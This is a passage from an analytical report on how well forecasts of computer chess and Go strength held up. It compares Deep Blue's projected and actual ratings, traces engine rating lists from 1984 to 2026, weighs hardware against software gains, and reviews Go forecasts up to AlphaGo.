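Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had played the better chess and missed his chances, and that one match did not show that Deep Blue was better than the best human. Levy (1997) placed it among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Chabris (1997) called it one of the greatest players of all time. Kasparov blamed his preparation. The strategy that won him the first game never worked again, and he faced "a totally new kind of intellectual challenge".

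### Comparing Deep Blue with the projection

In 1997 Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, about 168 times Deep Thought's speed. By the 200-point rule, that adds 2.9 plies and 570 points, for a predicted rating of about 3170. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, who was rated 2820, by 3.5–2.5. That score corresponds to a lead of 58 points, so Deep Blue's performance rating was about 2880.

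Regan's intrinsic performance ratings provide a second estimate that doesn't depend on the score. The engine Rybka 3 evaluates nearly every legal move in each position, which shows how much worse the chosen move was than the best one. Regan fitted a statistical model to thousands of games by players rated between 1600 and 2700 to find the typical pattern of errors at each level. He can then find the rating that best fits a new set of moves. He leaves out the first eight moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and positions where one side is already far ahead.

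| Estimate for Deep Blue | Rating |
|---|---|
| 1990 projection, at a billion positions a second | 3400 |
| Same rule, at the actual speed of 1997 | about 3170 |
| Performance rating from the 1997 score | about 2880 |
| Intrinsic performance rating, 1996 | 2915 ± 200 |
| Intrinsic performance rating, 1997 | 2850 ± 190 |
| Moravec's chart | 2700–2750 |

The rule's figure is above Regan's range for 1997. His method also has limits at this level, because it extends a model fitted to weaker players and measures how accurate the moves were, not how difficult they made the game for the opponent. It gives Kasparov only 2610 in 1996 and 2585 in 1997. The 1997 figure is more than 200 points below his official rating, though the gap is within the 260-point margin of error. The figures therefore do not support the view that Kasparov played better than Deep Blue in 1997, but they are too uncertain to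 refute it.

The lowest estimate comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. According to a chart caption in *Robot* (Moravec, 1998), program ratings rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences that machines could explore grew ten-millionfold. At a factor of six per ply, that growth is worth nine plies, so programs gained about 210 points per ply over four decades. This supports the rule less strongly than it appears to, because some of the gain came from better programming, which Moravec also credits.

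The end of the curve fits less well. Regan observes that a chart Moravec published in 1998 is close to a straight line up to Deep Thought 2, near 2700 at 11 plies, and would seem to justify extending the line to 3400. Deep Blue appears at 13 plies, well below the line. Moravec's rating for it seems too low for a machine that had just beaten a player rated 2820, so the chart probably exaggerates the shortfall. But even a rating of 2880 would be a gain of only about 180 points from two more plies, instead of the 400 the line implies.

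### Where the missing points went

The projection of 3400 was about 520 points above Deep Blue's performance rating. Deep Blue's lower search speed accounts for about 230 of those points. The 1990 plan called for 1,000 chips, each examining three million positions a second, for a total of about a billion after coordination losses. Deep Blue had 480 chips, each examining 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. By the 200-point rule, having fewer chips lowered the rating by about 80 points, and the slower speed of each chip lowered it by about 30.

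Poor coordination among the chips lost another 120 or so rating points. The team had planned for the system to reach about a third of its chips' combined speed, but it reached about an eighth. The chips together could have examined roughly a billion positions a second, the raw speed the team had promised, but the team could not keep them all busy. Campbell and colleagues acknowledged room for improvement and said they had deliberately worked on evaluation instead.

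The difference between the US and international scales accounts for perhaps another 100 points. The remaining 190 or so is the best available measure of how far the rule itself overestimated strength against Kasparov. Six games are too few to determine the number precisely, but the two matches together also suggest an overestimate. Even after the correction for scales, the rule predicts at least nine points out of twelve for the machine, which scored five and a half.

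On these figures, each extra ply of search from Deep Thought to Deep Blue added about 130 points against the champion. Some of that gain came from Deep Blue's evaluation, which contained far more chess knowledge than Deep Thought's, so depth alone added less than 130 points per ply. The shortfall could be due to diminishing returns or to Kasparov's skill at exploiting a computer's weaknesses, and the match results can't separate the two.

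The improvement between the matches also supports Berliner's view. Deep Blue's score put it 120 points below Kasparov in the first match and 58 above him in the second, a gain of almost 180 points. Its speed rose 1.3 to 2.5-fold, which is worth 25 to 100 points under the rule. Schaeffer and Plaat also thought the biggest advances were in the evaluation function, though the evidence is again just two six-game matches a year apart.

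### How the forecasts did

The table compares the dated forecasts with Deep Blue's match victory in May 1997 and includes two more from 1990. Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted a computer champion within four years, as reported in COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990). The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* that a computer would defeat the champion by 1998, according to AGIRecord's *Ray Kurzweil*.

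| Forecast | Made in | Date given | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| Berliner | 1989 | by 1993 | 4 years early |
| Levy's line | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Hsu, in the survey | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Adams | 1990 | by 1994 | 3 years early |
| Kaufman | 1989 | 1995 | 2 years early |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | by 1998 | correct |
| Survey median | 1989 | about 2000 | 3 years late |
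| Hyatt, in the survey | 1989 | 2000 | 3 years late |
| Survey mean | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy, in the survey | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Hyatt, revised | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |
| Cahlander | 1989 | never | wrong |

Hsu and colleagues made errors of all three kinds. They underestimated the time needed to design the chip, overestimated the speed of the finished machine and assumed too large a gain per ply. The schedule error accounted for most of the error in their predicted date. Their projected rating left enough margin that a machine more than 500 points below it could still win the match.

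Levy's line assumed only that the best programs would keep improving at the same rate, regardless of any engineering plan or the value of a ply, and they roughly did. Deep Thought's rating of 2552 in 1990 and Deep Blue's performance of about 2880 in 1997 give a gain of 47 points a year, close to the earlier rate, though the two figures come from different scales. Each ply was adding less than before, but IBM's special hardware raised speed unusually fast, doubling it about every fourteen months from August 1988 to May 1997.

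Hyatt's revision was wrong for a different reason. He assumed that programs had to stop misjudging quiet positions before they could beat Kasparov, but Deep Blue won with this weakness only partly fixed. He was right that programs misjudged many quiet positions, and right to doubt that Deep Blue would reach 14 plies. Its average was 12.2, not counting the extra depth in forcing lines.

The ranking of the projections depends on how crossover is defined. Whitley took Levy's question to mean the year a computer would have a higher rating than the champion. AI Impacts dates that event to 2006, subject to the reservations about separate rating pools already described. By that definition, the survey's mean of 2005 was one year early and Levy's line was twelve years early.

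## 1997 to 2026: chess programs after the defeat of the champion

IBM retired Deep Blue after the 1997 match without giving Kasparov a third match. Most of the programs that faced leading players over the next nine years were commercial and ran on much more ordinary computers. At first they could only tie their matches. The scores and intrinsic performance ratings below come from Regan.

| Year | Program and opponents | Program's score | Program's intrinsic rating | Opponents' intrinsic rating |
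|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Deep Junior, Dortmund tournament | 4.5 out of 9 | 2845 | 2605 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz, Vladimir Kramnik | 4 out of 8 | 3055 | 2885 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior, Kasparov | 3 out of 6 | 2855 | 2750 |
| 2003 | Fritz X3D, Kasparov | 2 out of 4 | 2955 | 2475 |
| 2004 | Three programs, Bilbao team event | 8.5 out of 12 | 2835 to 3045 | 2510 to 2910 |
| 2005 | Three programs, Bilbao team event | 8 out of 12 | 2705 to 3085 | 2600 to 2935 |
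| 2005 | Hydra, Michael Adams | 5.5 out of 6 | 3160 | 2825 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz, Kramnik | 4 out of 6 | 2985 | 2740 |

From 2000 to 2003 the programs scored 13.5 points out of 27. Kramnik had taken the world title from Kasparov in 2000, so three of the four events were matches against the champion or the top-rated player. An even score over 27 games has a margin of error of about 100 rating points either way. In all four events the program's moves were more accurate by Regan's measure, but his margins of error run from 140 to almost 400 points. The measure also gives higher scores to moves like those of the engine Rybka 3, so it may favour other engines over people.

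Coding Horror's *Chess* quotes an analyst from those years who concluded that computers had caught up with the best grandmasters but might not pull ahead, because the best grandmasters were improving just as fast. The analyst noted that the top 20 players kept drawing their matches with computers, while the rest of the top 200 were scoring 35% to 40%, the same as a few years earlier.

The programs pulled ahead almost at once. In the four events from 2004 to 2006 they scored 26 points out of 36, or 72%, equivalent to a lead of about 165 rating points. Hydra, which like Deep Blue used special chess hardware, beat Adams, one of the world's top ten, by 5.5–0.5. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a personal computer, beat Kramnik, then the undisputed champion, by 4–2. Kramnik overlooked a checkmate in one move in the second game, so the score probably overstates the program's advantage a little. No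 reigning champion has played a comparable match since. Leading players have instead used engines for preparation or as partners in mixed teams.

### The date of the crossover under each test

These results, together with the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings, give a date for most of the possible meanings of "stronger".

| Test | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One win against a grandmaster | 1977 in fast chess, 1988 at tournament speed | Chess 4.6 against Stean, Deep Thought against Larsen |
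| A match win against the champion | 1997 with special hardware, 2006 on a personal computer | Deep Blue against Kasparov, Deep Fritz against Kramnik |
| A higher rating than any human | 2006 | Rybka 1.2 at 2902, against Kasparov's record of 2851 |
| Three points out of four against the best human | between 2005 and 2008 | Hydra's win over Adams, then Deep Rybka 3 at 3238 |
| No realistic chance for any human | no firm date | a lead of about 700 points in 2023, on unconnected scales |

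The date for a reliable majority depends partly on comparing engine ratings with human ratings, but it holds even after a large correction. At the end of 2008, Deep Rybka 3 was rated 387 points above Kasparov's record. If each engine point above 2800 equals only 0.7 of a human point, as Laskos supposed, the lead shrinks to about 255 points, which is still more than the 200 required.

The strictest test requires a lead of about 800 points. When the Swedish list ended in 2023, its top program was 704 points above Carlsen's peak, so it fell short even before any correction for stretched engine ratings. Small machines also passed the easier tests. In 2009 a phone running Pocket Fritz scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament in Argentina, and Regan puts the quality of its moves at 2905, slightly above his figure for Deep Blue in 1997.

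### The Swedish list from 1984 to 2023

The best long record of progress is the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF). Johan Enroth founded the association's forerunner in 1979 in connection with the magazine PLY, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF*. Members run matches between programs, usually of 40 games, on a few standard machines. Each side has two hours for its first 40 moves and an hour for every 20 after that, according to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-12* (2019). The programs start from stored collections of opening moves, called opening books.

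A new entry appears on the SSDF rating list after 100 to 300 games, when its rating is still uncertain. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022) describes an extreme case, Mephisto Roma II, a chess computer from 1989 that was identical to an earlier model except for a slower processor. After 100 games, it was rated 27 points higher than the faster model, which had played 1,519.

The leading rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3586 in 2023, or 50 points a year, but the pace varied.

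| Period | Leader's rating at start and end | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–2007 | 1631 to 2935 | 57 |
| 2007–2008 | 2935 to 3238 | 303 |
| 2008–2012 | 3238 to 3221 | −4 |
| 2012–2020 | 3221 to 3573 | 44 |
| 2020–2023 | 3573 to 3586 | 4 |

AI Impacts fitted a straight line to the ratings up to 2018 and found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress on that trend. The largest, in 2008, equalled four years. For most of the list's history, someone extrapolating the line would have predicted the next leader's rating to within a few years of progress.

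*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) works out how much of the 2008 jump came from the new test machine, which had twice the processor speed of the old one, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. The average program on the list gained 120 points at the time. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also showed a jump when Rybka 3 arrived, but it was roughly 120 points smaller. That leaves about 180 points for better software in a single year, more than three years of progress at the usual rate of 50 points a year.

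The flat period that followed made 2013 a bad year for judging the trend. Grace noted that many people credited open-source engines, whose code anyone can read and copy, with a burst of progress, but she found none in the ratings since 2008. Over the next seven years the leader gained more than 330 points, and the open-source engine Stockfish held first place for much of that time. In 2017 the leader passed 3400, the rating that Deep Blue's builders had projected for their machine in 1990. But that year Regan found no engine above 3230 on the list of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which rates a separate pool on its own scale.

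After 2020 the top ratings on the Swedish list almost stopped rising. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) gave Stockfish 15 the same rating as Stockfish 13. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), a neural-network engine running on a graphics card, became the first to pass 3600, with 3610 after 297 games in *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). Its rating had dropped to 3586 after 600 games. Some of its early lead was luck, as is likely whenever a newcomer takes first place after few games.

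*SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) is the last edition of the list. It covers 164,540 games between 440 combinations of program and machine. The top ten were rated within 30 points of one another, with margins of error of about 25 to 50 points. Stockfish 16 and Lc0 scored 20 points each in their 40-game match.

### From 2023 to 2026

No later list continues the Swedish scale, but other testers have kept measuring new versions. Pohl (2026) plays 3,000 slow games between each new version of Stockfish and the latest official release. As of 5 December 2026, Stockfish 19 (released that September) was 94 points above Stockfish 16 (June 2023), a gain of about 30 points a year. The newest development version was another 14 points ahead. Pohl calls his units "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engines have had no realistic human ratings since they became superhuman.

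Stockfish also has closer rivals than before. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) reports two lists for games in which the pieces start on unusual squares. Reckless, a newer engine, was rated 4101 to Stockfish 18's 4093 on one list, and 3822 to Stockfish's 3829 on the other. The lists are separate rating pools, so their levels differ. In April 2026, Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41 in the 100-game TCEC final (*TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026). It was Stockfish's twelfth title in a row (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*).

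### How much came from hardware and how much from software

Grace estimated that chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and that faster hardware accounted for roughly half of the gain. She called the estimates of hardware's effect "very noisy". Levy and Newborn had argued that searching one ply deeper adds 200 points, since programs gained about that much for each ply that faster machines added between 1978 and 1989. Grace objected that this assumes software did not improve during those eleven years. On equal hardware, the best engine of 2013 was 256 points above the best of early 2006, so software alone had been adding more than 30 points a year.

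The Swedish list allows a rough check of her estimate. From 2001 to 2007 its leading programs all ran on the same model of computer, and the top rating still rose by 226 points, or 38 a year. Including the change of computer in 2008, the top rating rose by 529 points in seven years. If 120 of those points came from the new computer, hardware accounted for 23% of the gain. That share depends on the years chosen, though, and the association's old computer was already outdated when it was replaced.

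Later hardware has added even less on this list. The machine introduced in 2017 has twice as many cores as the 2008 one and a 50% higher clock speed. By the association's old rule of 70 points per doubling, that should add at least 110 points. Five engine versions on Sandin's list have ratings on both machines, and they rate 28 to 79 points higher on the newer one, or 54 on average. The comparison is indirect, because the entries on the older machine mostly played one another.

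Much of the software gain came from searching fewer moves. With alpha-beta pruning alone, each extra ply multiplies the work by about six. Regan describes two further methods. In late move reductions, the program ranks the moves in a position by their results in the previous, shallower search, then searches only the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply. In the second method, when a move seems to refute the opponent's play, the program tests it by letting the opponent move twice in a row. If the opponent is still badly off, the program abandons that line without searching it fully.

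Together these methods bring the factor per ply below two. Ten million positions are enough for about nine plies at a factor of six but 23 plies at a factor of two. However, the result is no longer guaranteed to match that of a full search, and the program may find a subtle checkmate later than it otherwise would. The benefit has far outweighed this drawback. Regan cites a 2014 experiment in which a then-current engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times as fast.

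### Running old engines on new machines

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, pointed out a difficulty with any single split between hardware and software. Programmers design each engine for the computers of its time. Part of what looks like better software is therefore software that makes better use of a large machine, and it would have been worth little on an old one. He proposed two matches to separate these effects:

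- The old engine plays on the hardware of its own time, and the tester finds out how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. This measures how much better the new methods are at the old level of play.
- The new engine plays on modern hardware, and the tester finds out how much compute the old engine needs to match it. This measures the same improvement plus the new engine's adaptation to large computers.

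The second match is hard to arrange if the engines differ greatly in strength. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against a recent Stockfish on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the result could not show how much weaker Rebel was.

Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. Version 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match version 13. Good home processors had become about eight times as fast over those years, and with eight times as much compute, version 3 gained 189 rating points. The two versions were 379 points apart on the CCRL list and 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions of the engine play one another. Since 189 is half of the first gap and 30% of the second, Hippke credited compute with 30% to 50% of the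 progress and software with the rest. He used only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

That calculation overstates hardware's share of the progress. Both gaps come from tests in which the two versions had equal computing power, so they measure only the gain from software. Total progress from 2013 to 2021 is the software gap plus the 189 points from faster machines. That comes to 568 to 820 points, of which hardware contributed 23% to 33%. Counting in doublings of speed gives a similar share, three eighths, because software was worth five doublings and hardware supplied three.

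Christiano's distinction matters more over longer periods. Hippke also tested Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, against Stockfish 8 from 2016. The newer engine could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the compute. The price of a given amount of compute fell far more than a thousandfold over the same two decades, so hardware contributed much more than software to reaching the 1995 level. Software contributed more to reaching the 2015 level, because Fritz could hardly play that well on hardware of any speed. Software's share of the progress therefore depends on the level of play, and a forecaster has to use the share for the level in question.

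Even the fiftyfold saving may include some adaptation, since modern engines use far more memory to store positions they have already examined. Since version 12, Stockfish has also used a neural network to evaluate positions. Tests that count only the compute used during a game leave out the compute needed to train such a network, which nobody could have afforded in 1995.

In Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Stockfish 8 played against itself at progressively lower speeds, with one side allowed half as much time. Halving the compute lowered its rating by 14 points at 17.5 million positions a move and by 335 points at 8,500. Extra compute therefore helped much less when the program already had a lot, although some of the matches had only 100 games and the results are uneven.

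Stockfish 8 had a rating of 2800 even when it searched only about 68,000 positions a move. Deep Blue played at roughly that level by examining more than 22 billion positions in three minutes, over 300,000 times as many. Hippke concluded that a good home computer of 1997 could have matched Kasparov with the software of 2016. Home computers did not reach that level until about 2006. The estimate depends on a chain of engine ratings, but an error of 100 points would change the year only slightly.

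### Why ratings flatten while play improves

Diminishing returns to compute are one reason for a flatter curve. Another is that chess games can be drawn. Regan's argument for a rating ceiling starts from the almost universal belief that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A perfect player would then never lose, but a strong engine could still draw some share *d* of its games against that player. The engine's expected score is then *d*/2, which the Elo formula converts into a rating difference:

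rating difference = 400 × log₁₀(2/*d* − 1)

If the engine draws 20% of the games and loses the rest, it scores 10% of the points. Its opponent scores nine times as many, which corresponds to an Elo rating difference of 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 380 points. A higher draw rate makes the difference smaller, so no opponent can earn a rating more than about 380 points above the engine by playing it, as long as the engine draws at least 20% of the games.

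| Share of games drawn against perfect play | Engine's expected score | Points below perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 512 |
| 20% | 10% | 382 |
| 50% | 25% | 191 |
| 80% | 40% | 70 |
| 90% | 45% | 35 |
| 99% | 49.5% | 3 |

If an engine halves its losses against perfect play from 20 games in a hundred to 10, its rating rises by only 35 points. Halving them again adds about 17. An engine can therefore keep halving its losses at a steady pace while its rating curve becomes almost flat. Regan adds the condition that the engine may have to vary its moves at random, even if that means choosing slightly worse ones, because an opponent who could predict every reply might find a way to win each time.

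Regan's intrinsic ratings flatten for a different reason. They are based on Rybka 3's evaluations of the moves, so an engine that plays better than Rybka 3 does not get a higher rating for it. Regan expects this method to stop distinguishing between players somewhere below 3100. The winners of the computer championships of 2011, 2013 and 2015 had intrinsic ratings of 3065, 2995 and 2970, but this apparent decline may not mean that the engines got weaker.

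Draws are now so common between top engines that testers choose openings to prevent them. Pohl starts each pair of games from a position in which White already has a clear advantage, and the engines swap sides for the second game. Even so, 63.4% of his 39,000 games were draws. White won 14,231 of the rest and Black won 41. The TCEC organisers also choose the finalists' openings. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports a draw rate of 47% for that season's final, and its *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports 43 draws in 100 games, with 36 wins for Stockfish and 21 for Lc0.

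Stockfish 18 drew 62.1% of its 27,000 games against nine other engines in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, and 70% of those against Reckless. On a hobbyist list called SCCT, stronger versions of Stockfish generally draw more often, with rates of 54% for Stockfish 12, 78% for Stockfish 16 and 73% for Stockfish 18.

The conditions of a test therefore greatly affect how much progress it shows. From Stockfish 12 to 16, the engine gained 35 points on the last Swedish list but 113 on SCCT's. From Stockfish 16 to 18, it gained 28 points on SCCT's list and 64 in Pohl's tests, where unbalanced openings give the stronger engine more chances to win. The near-standstill on the Swedish list after 2020 is weak evidence that engines had stopped improving.

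No one knows how close engines are to the ceiling of perfect play. An engine that drew 70% of its games against a perfect opponent and lost the rest would be about 107 rating points below it, but Stockfish is not perfect, and a perfect opponent would presumably win some of the games that Stockfish draws. Unbalanced openings bias the figure the other way, because they produce losses that an engine could have avoided from the normal starting position. Computers have worked out perfect play only for positions with very few pieces. A game begins with 32 pieces, and the tables Regan describes, which cover positions with up to seven, take up 140 terabytes.

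## 1997 to 2017: forecasts for Go and the arrival of AlphaGo

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, the New York Times wrote that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer" (quoted by Wei in *Notch one more for computers*). AlphaGo did so less than nineteen years later. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more territory wins. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but in 1998 the computer scientist Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave the leading program, Many Faces of Go, a 29-stone head start and still beat it.

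In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player puts several stones on the board before the stronger player's first move, and the number of stones measures the gap in strength between them. One amateur grade is worth about one stone. Beginners start near 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu, and stronger amateurs count up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have their own nine dan grades, which are closer together. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats each professional grade as a third of a stone and the highest as equal to amateur 9 dan.

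Handicaps let forecasters measure Go programs directly against professionals long before the programs could compete on even terms. A program that loses nearly every even game to the champion is difficult to rate from those results. With a nine-stone handicap, however, a program nine stones weaker than a professional can win about half its games.

### Why chess-style search failed at Go

Alpha-beta search needs a quick way to evaluate the positions where it stops. Counting the pieces is a reasonable start in chess, but in Go all stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group can escape capture, which may not become clear for another thirty moves. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called the principles of Go "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess", according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*.

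Go also takes more computation to search. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 38 in chess. Even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply multiplies the work by about 16 (√250), compared with about six in chess. By searching 1.7 million positions, a chess program can look eight plies ahead, but a Go program can look only about five. Searching one ply deeper in Go requires four doublings of speed, and the extra depth helps little if the program misjudges the positions it reaches.

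Programmers therefore relied on hand-written rules about good moves, and progress was slow. From 1985 to 2000, the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered prizes to programs that could beat trainee professionals, who were about amateur 6 dan. computer-go.info's *Human-Computer Go Challenges* lists a win by Goliath with a 17-stone handicap in 1991 and one by HandTalk with 11 stones in 1997, an average gain of one stone a year. No program won with nine stones, and none came close to the prize of 40 million Taiwanese dollars for winning on even terms.

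Even these results overstated the programs' strength, because the trainees had hardly played them before. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur ranked 5 kyu, studied HandTalk's weaknesses over many games, then beat it after giving it a 17-stone handicap. His win implied that HandTalk ranked below 20 kyu, whereas the trainees' results had implied about 6 kyu. He may have played a weaker commercial version, but that could hardly explain the whole difference.

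From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors barely improved Go programs. Forecasters therefore had little basis for predicting progress in Go from computer speed, as others had done for chess.

### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a search method that needed no evaluation of unfinished positions. A French team was working on a closely related one. The method, now called Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps:

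1. From the current position, the program follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. It plays a quick, partly random game from there to the end.
3. It counts the territory and records the winner, which is easy once a game is over.
4. It updates the record of every move it followed, then starts again.

After thousands of simulated games, the program plays the move it has tried most often. The difficulty lies in the first step, because a program that always follows the move with the best record may abandon a good move after a few unlucky simulations. Kocsis and Szepesvári's rule chooses the move with the highest value of

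*w*/*n* + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of simulations in which the program has tried the move, *w* is the number of those it won, *N* is the number of simulations from the position, and *c* is a constant that the programmer sets. The second term is large for moves with few trials. Suppose that after 100 simulations one move has won 60 of 80 and another 12 of 20, and *c* is 1. The first move has the better record, 0.75 against 0.60, but its total is 0.99 and the other's is 1.08, so the program tries the second move next.

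Every additional simulation makes the estimates more reliable, and hundreds of processors can run simulations at once. Faster hardware therefore improved Go programs again. The random element also made a program's mistakes harder to reproduce, so opponents gained less from studying the program.

### Progress and slowdown, 2008 to 2015

The program Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 on KGS, a server where people and programs play Go against one another, according to a blog post by Chris Ball forwarded in *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* (Leitl, 2012). In March 2012, Zen reached 6 dan in fast games. One player wrote that month in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) that many people had expected programs to stall after reaching the dan ranks, "but it just hasn't happened". Zen first reached 7 dan in January 2016, but only briefly.

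Handicap games against professionals followed the same course. The table lists some of the programs' best results.

| Date | Program | Professional opponent | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Chou Chun-Hsun, 9 dan | 7 |
| November 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 6 |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 |
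| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 4 |

Programs gained five stones in less than four years, then none in the next three. The list omits their defeats, so it somewhat overstates their strength, but the defeats also point to a slowdown. Crazy Stone lost to Cho with a three-stone handicap in March 2015, and that September Müller (2015) wrote that programs sometimes beat professionals with four stones but lost with three. Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in 2014 and Zen 3–1 a year later.

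Weaknesses in the simulations may have caused the slowdown. Huang and Müller found in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* that programs handled local fights much better than several fights at once. If survival depends on one exact sequence of replies, simulated players that choose moves partly at random will usually miss it, and the win counts will be misleading. Huang later worked on AlphaGo.

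Grace estimated in 2013 that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, with roughly half the gain due to hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes how she estimated the gain from each doubling of computer speed and credited software with the rest of the improvement. She also found that each doubling added less than the one before.

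### The forecasts

The first well-known forecast was a bet between Darren Cook, a software developer, and John Tromp, a computer scientist ranked 1 kyu. In 1997 Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1 dan. Tromp thought the answers were too optimistic and bet Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, as Ball (2012) recounts in *Computers are very good at the game of Go*.

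In December 2010 Tromp beat Many Faces of Go 4–0. Most voters in *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), a forum poll, had expected him to win, although Zen was already ranked 3 dan on KGS. Zen's author did not take part, and the terms initially limited Cook to about $5,000 of hardware that he could bring to the match, according to computer-go.info. Tromp had also improved to 2 dan, so the program needed to be stronger than the original question implied. Zen beat him 3–1 in a rematch in January 2012, so Tromp had won the bet with about a year to spare. He and Cook had not assumed any particular gain per doubling, and neither could have known that a new search method would appear nine years into the bet.

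#### Hearn's 32 years

Bob Hearn of Dartmouth College made the most explicit calculation in August 2008, after MoGo had beaten Kim with nine stones on a supercomputer. He posted it to a mailing list for Go programmers the following February. One of MoGo's programmers had told him that doubling the amount of calculation let the program win 63% of games against its former self. Hearn equated that with half a stone and continued:

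- Half a stone per doubling means that each full stone needs two doublings, or four times the computing power.
- If computer speed doubles every two years, each stone takes four years.
- Kim thought that a game with eight stones would be hard for him, so MoGo was about eight stones behind.
- Eight stones at four years each take 32 years, which gives a date of 2040.

A 63% score corresponds to 92 rating points, so Hearn assumed about 185 points per stone and a gap of about 1,480 points. Closing the gap would take 16 doublings of computing power, or a machine 65,536 times as powerful as a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores. His own intuition had been that it would take about ten years. He noted that the 63% score might not hold indefinitely, or against opponents other than the program itself. He also noted that he had not allowed for improvements in the Monte Carlo method, which he guessed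 might take a decade off the total.

He greatly underestimated them, and evidence of this appeared within weeks of the calculation. In September 2008 Crazy Stone, running on eight cores, beat Aoba with an eight-stone handicap. On computer-go.info's scale, that win implies that Crazy Stone was about as strong as MoGo, which had used 400 times as many cores. By Hearn's rule, 400 times the hardware is worth more than four stones, or 17 years of progress. The comparison rests on single games and on different machines, but it suggests that differences in software were already worth about half the gap he expected hardware to close.

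#### Yamashita's line and Coulom's guess

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, the author of the program Aya, extended the trend in program strength and predicted that programs would overtake people in four years (Brundage 2016, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*). Like Levy's line in chess, his forecast assumed only that programs would keep improving at the past rate, not that each doubling would bring a particular gain.

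The handicap games lead to almost the same date. The programs' handicap fell from nine stones in August 2008 to five in August 2011, and at that rate it would have reached zero by the spring of 2015. Hayashi's rank was two grades below Kim's, and correcting for this moves the date to mid-2016. Yamashita's line did not allow for a slowdown, and one began the next year. If he had redrawn the line in 2015, he would have obtained a much later date.

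Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, made his forecast during the slowdown. After his program beat Yoda with four stones in March 2014, he guessed that it would take another ten years to beat the best players without a handicap. That implies 0.4 stones a year, less than half of Grace's long-run rate. By Hearn's rule, faster hardware alone would have taken 16 years, so Coulom's guess allowed for some better software, but not for neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. That December, two groups published networks that predicted experts' Go moves unusually well. Irpan (2016) points out that news reports that year quoted Coulom's guess without mentioning that it predated these results.

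In 2011, a player in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* thought programs might surpass humans in ten years. In 2012, another player told Althofer in *Provocative Question* that it would take at least five years, while a third doubted that Monte Carlo search could ever reach the level of top professionals. In January 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, and Bowling said five years at most. The table compares the main forecasts with AlphaGo's match victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016.

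| Forecast | Made in | Assumed gain per doubling | Date given | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1997 | none stated | 2097 or later | at least 81 years late |
| Hearn's calculation | 2008 | half a stone, 92 points | 2040 | 24 years late |
| Hearn's intuition | 2008 | none | about 2018 | 2 years late |
| Yamashita | 2011 | none, a trend over time | 2015 | 1 year early |
| Coulom | 2014 | none stated | 2024 | 8 years late |
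| Bowling | 2015 | none stated | by 2020 | correct |

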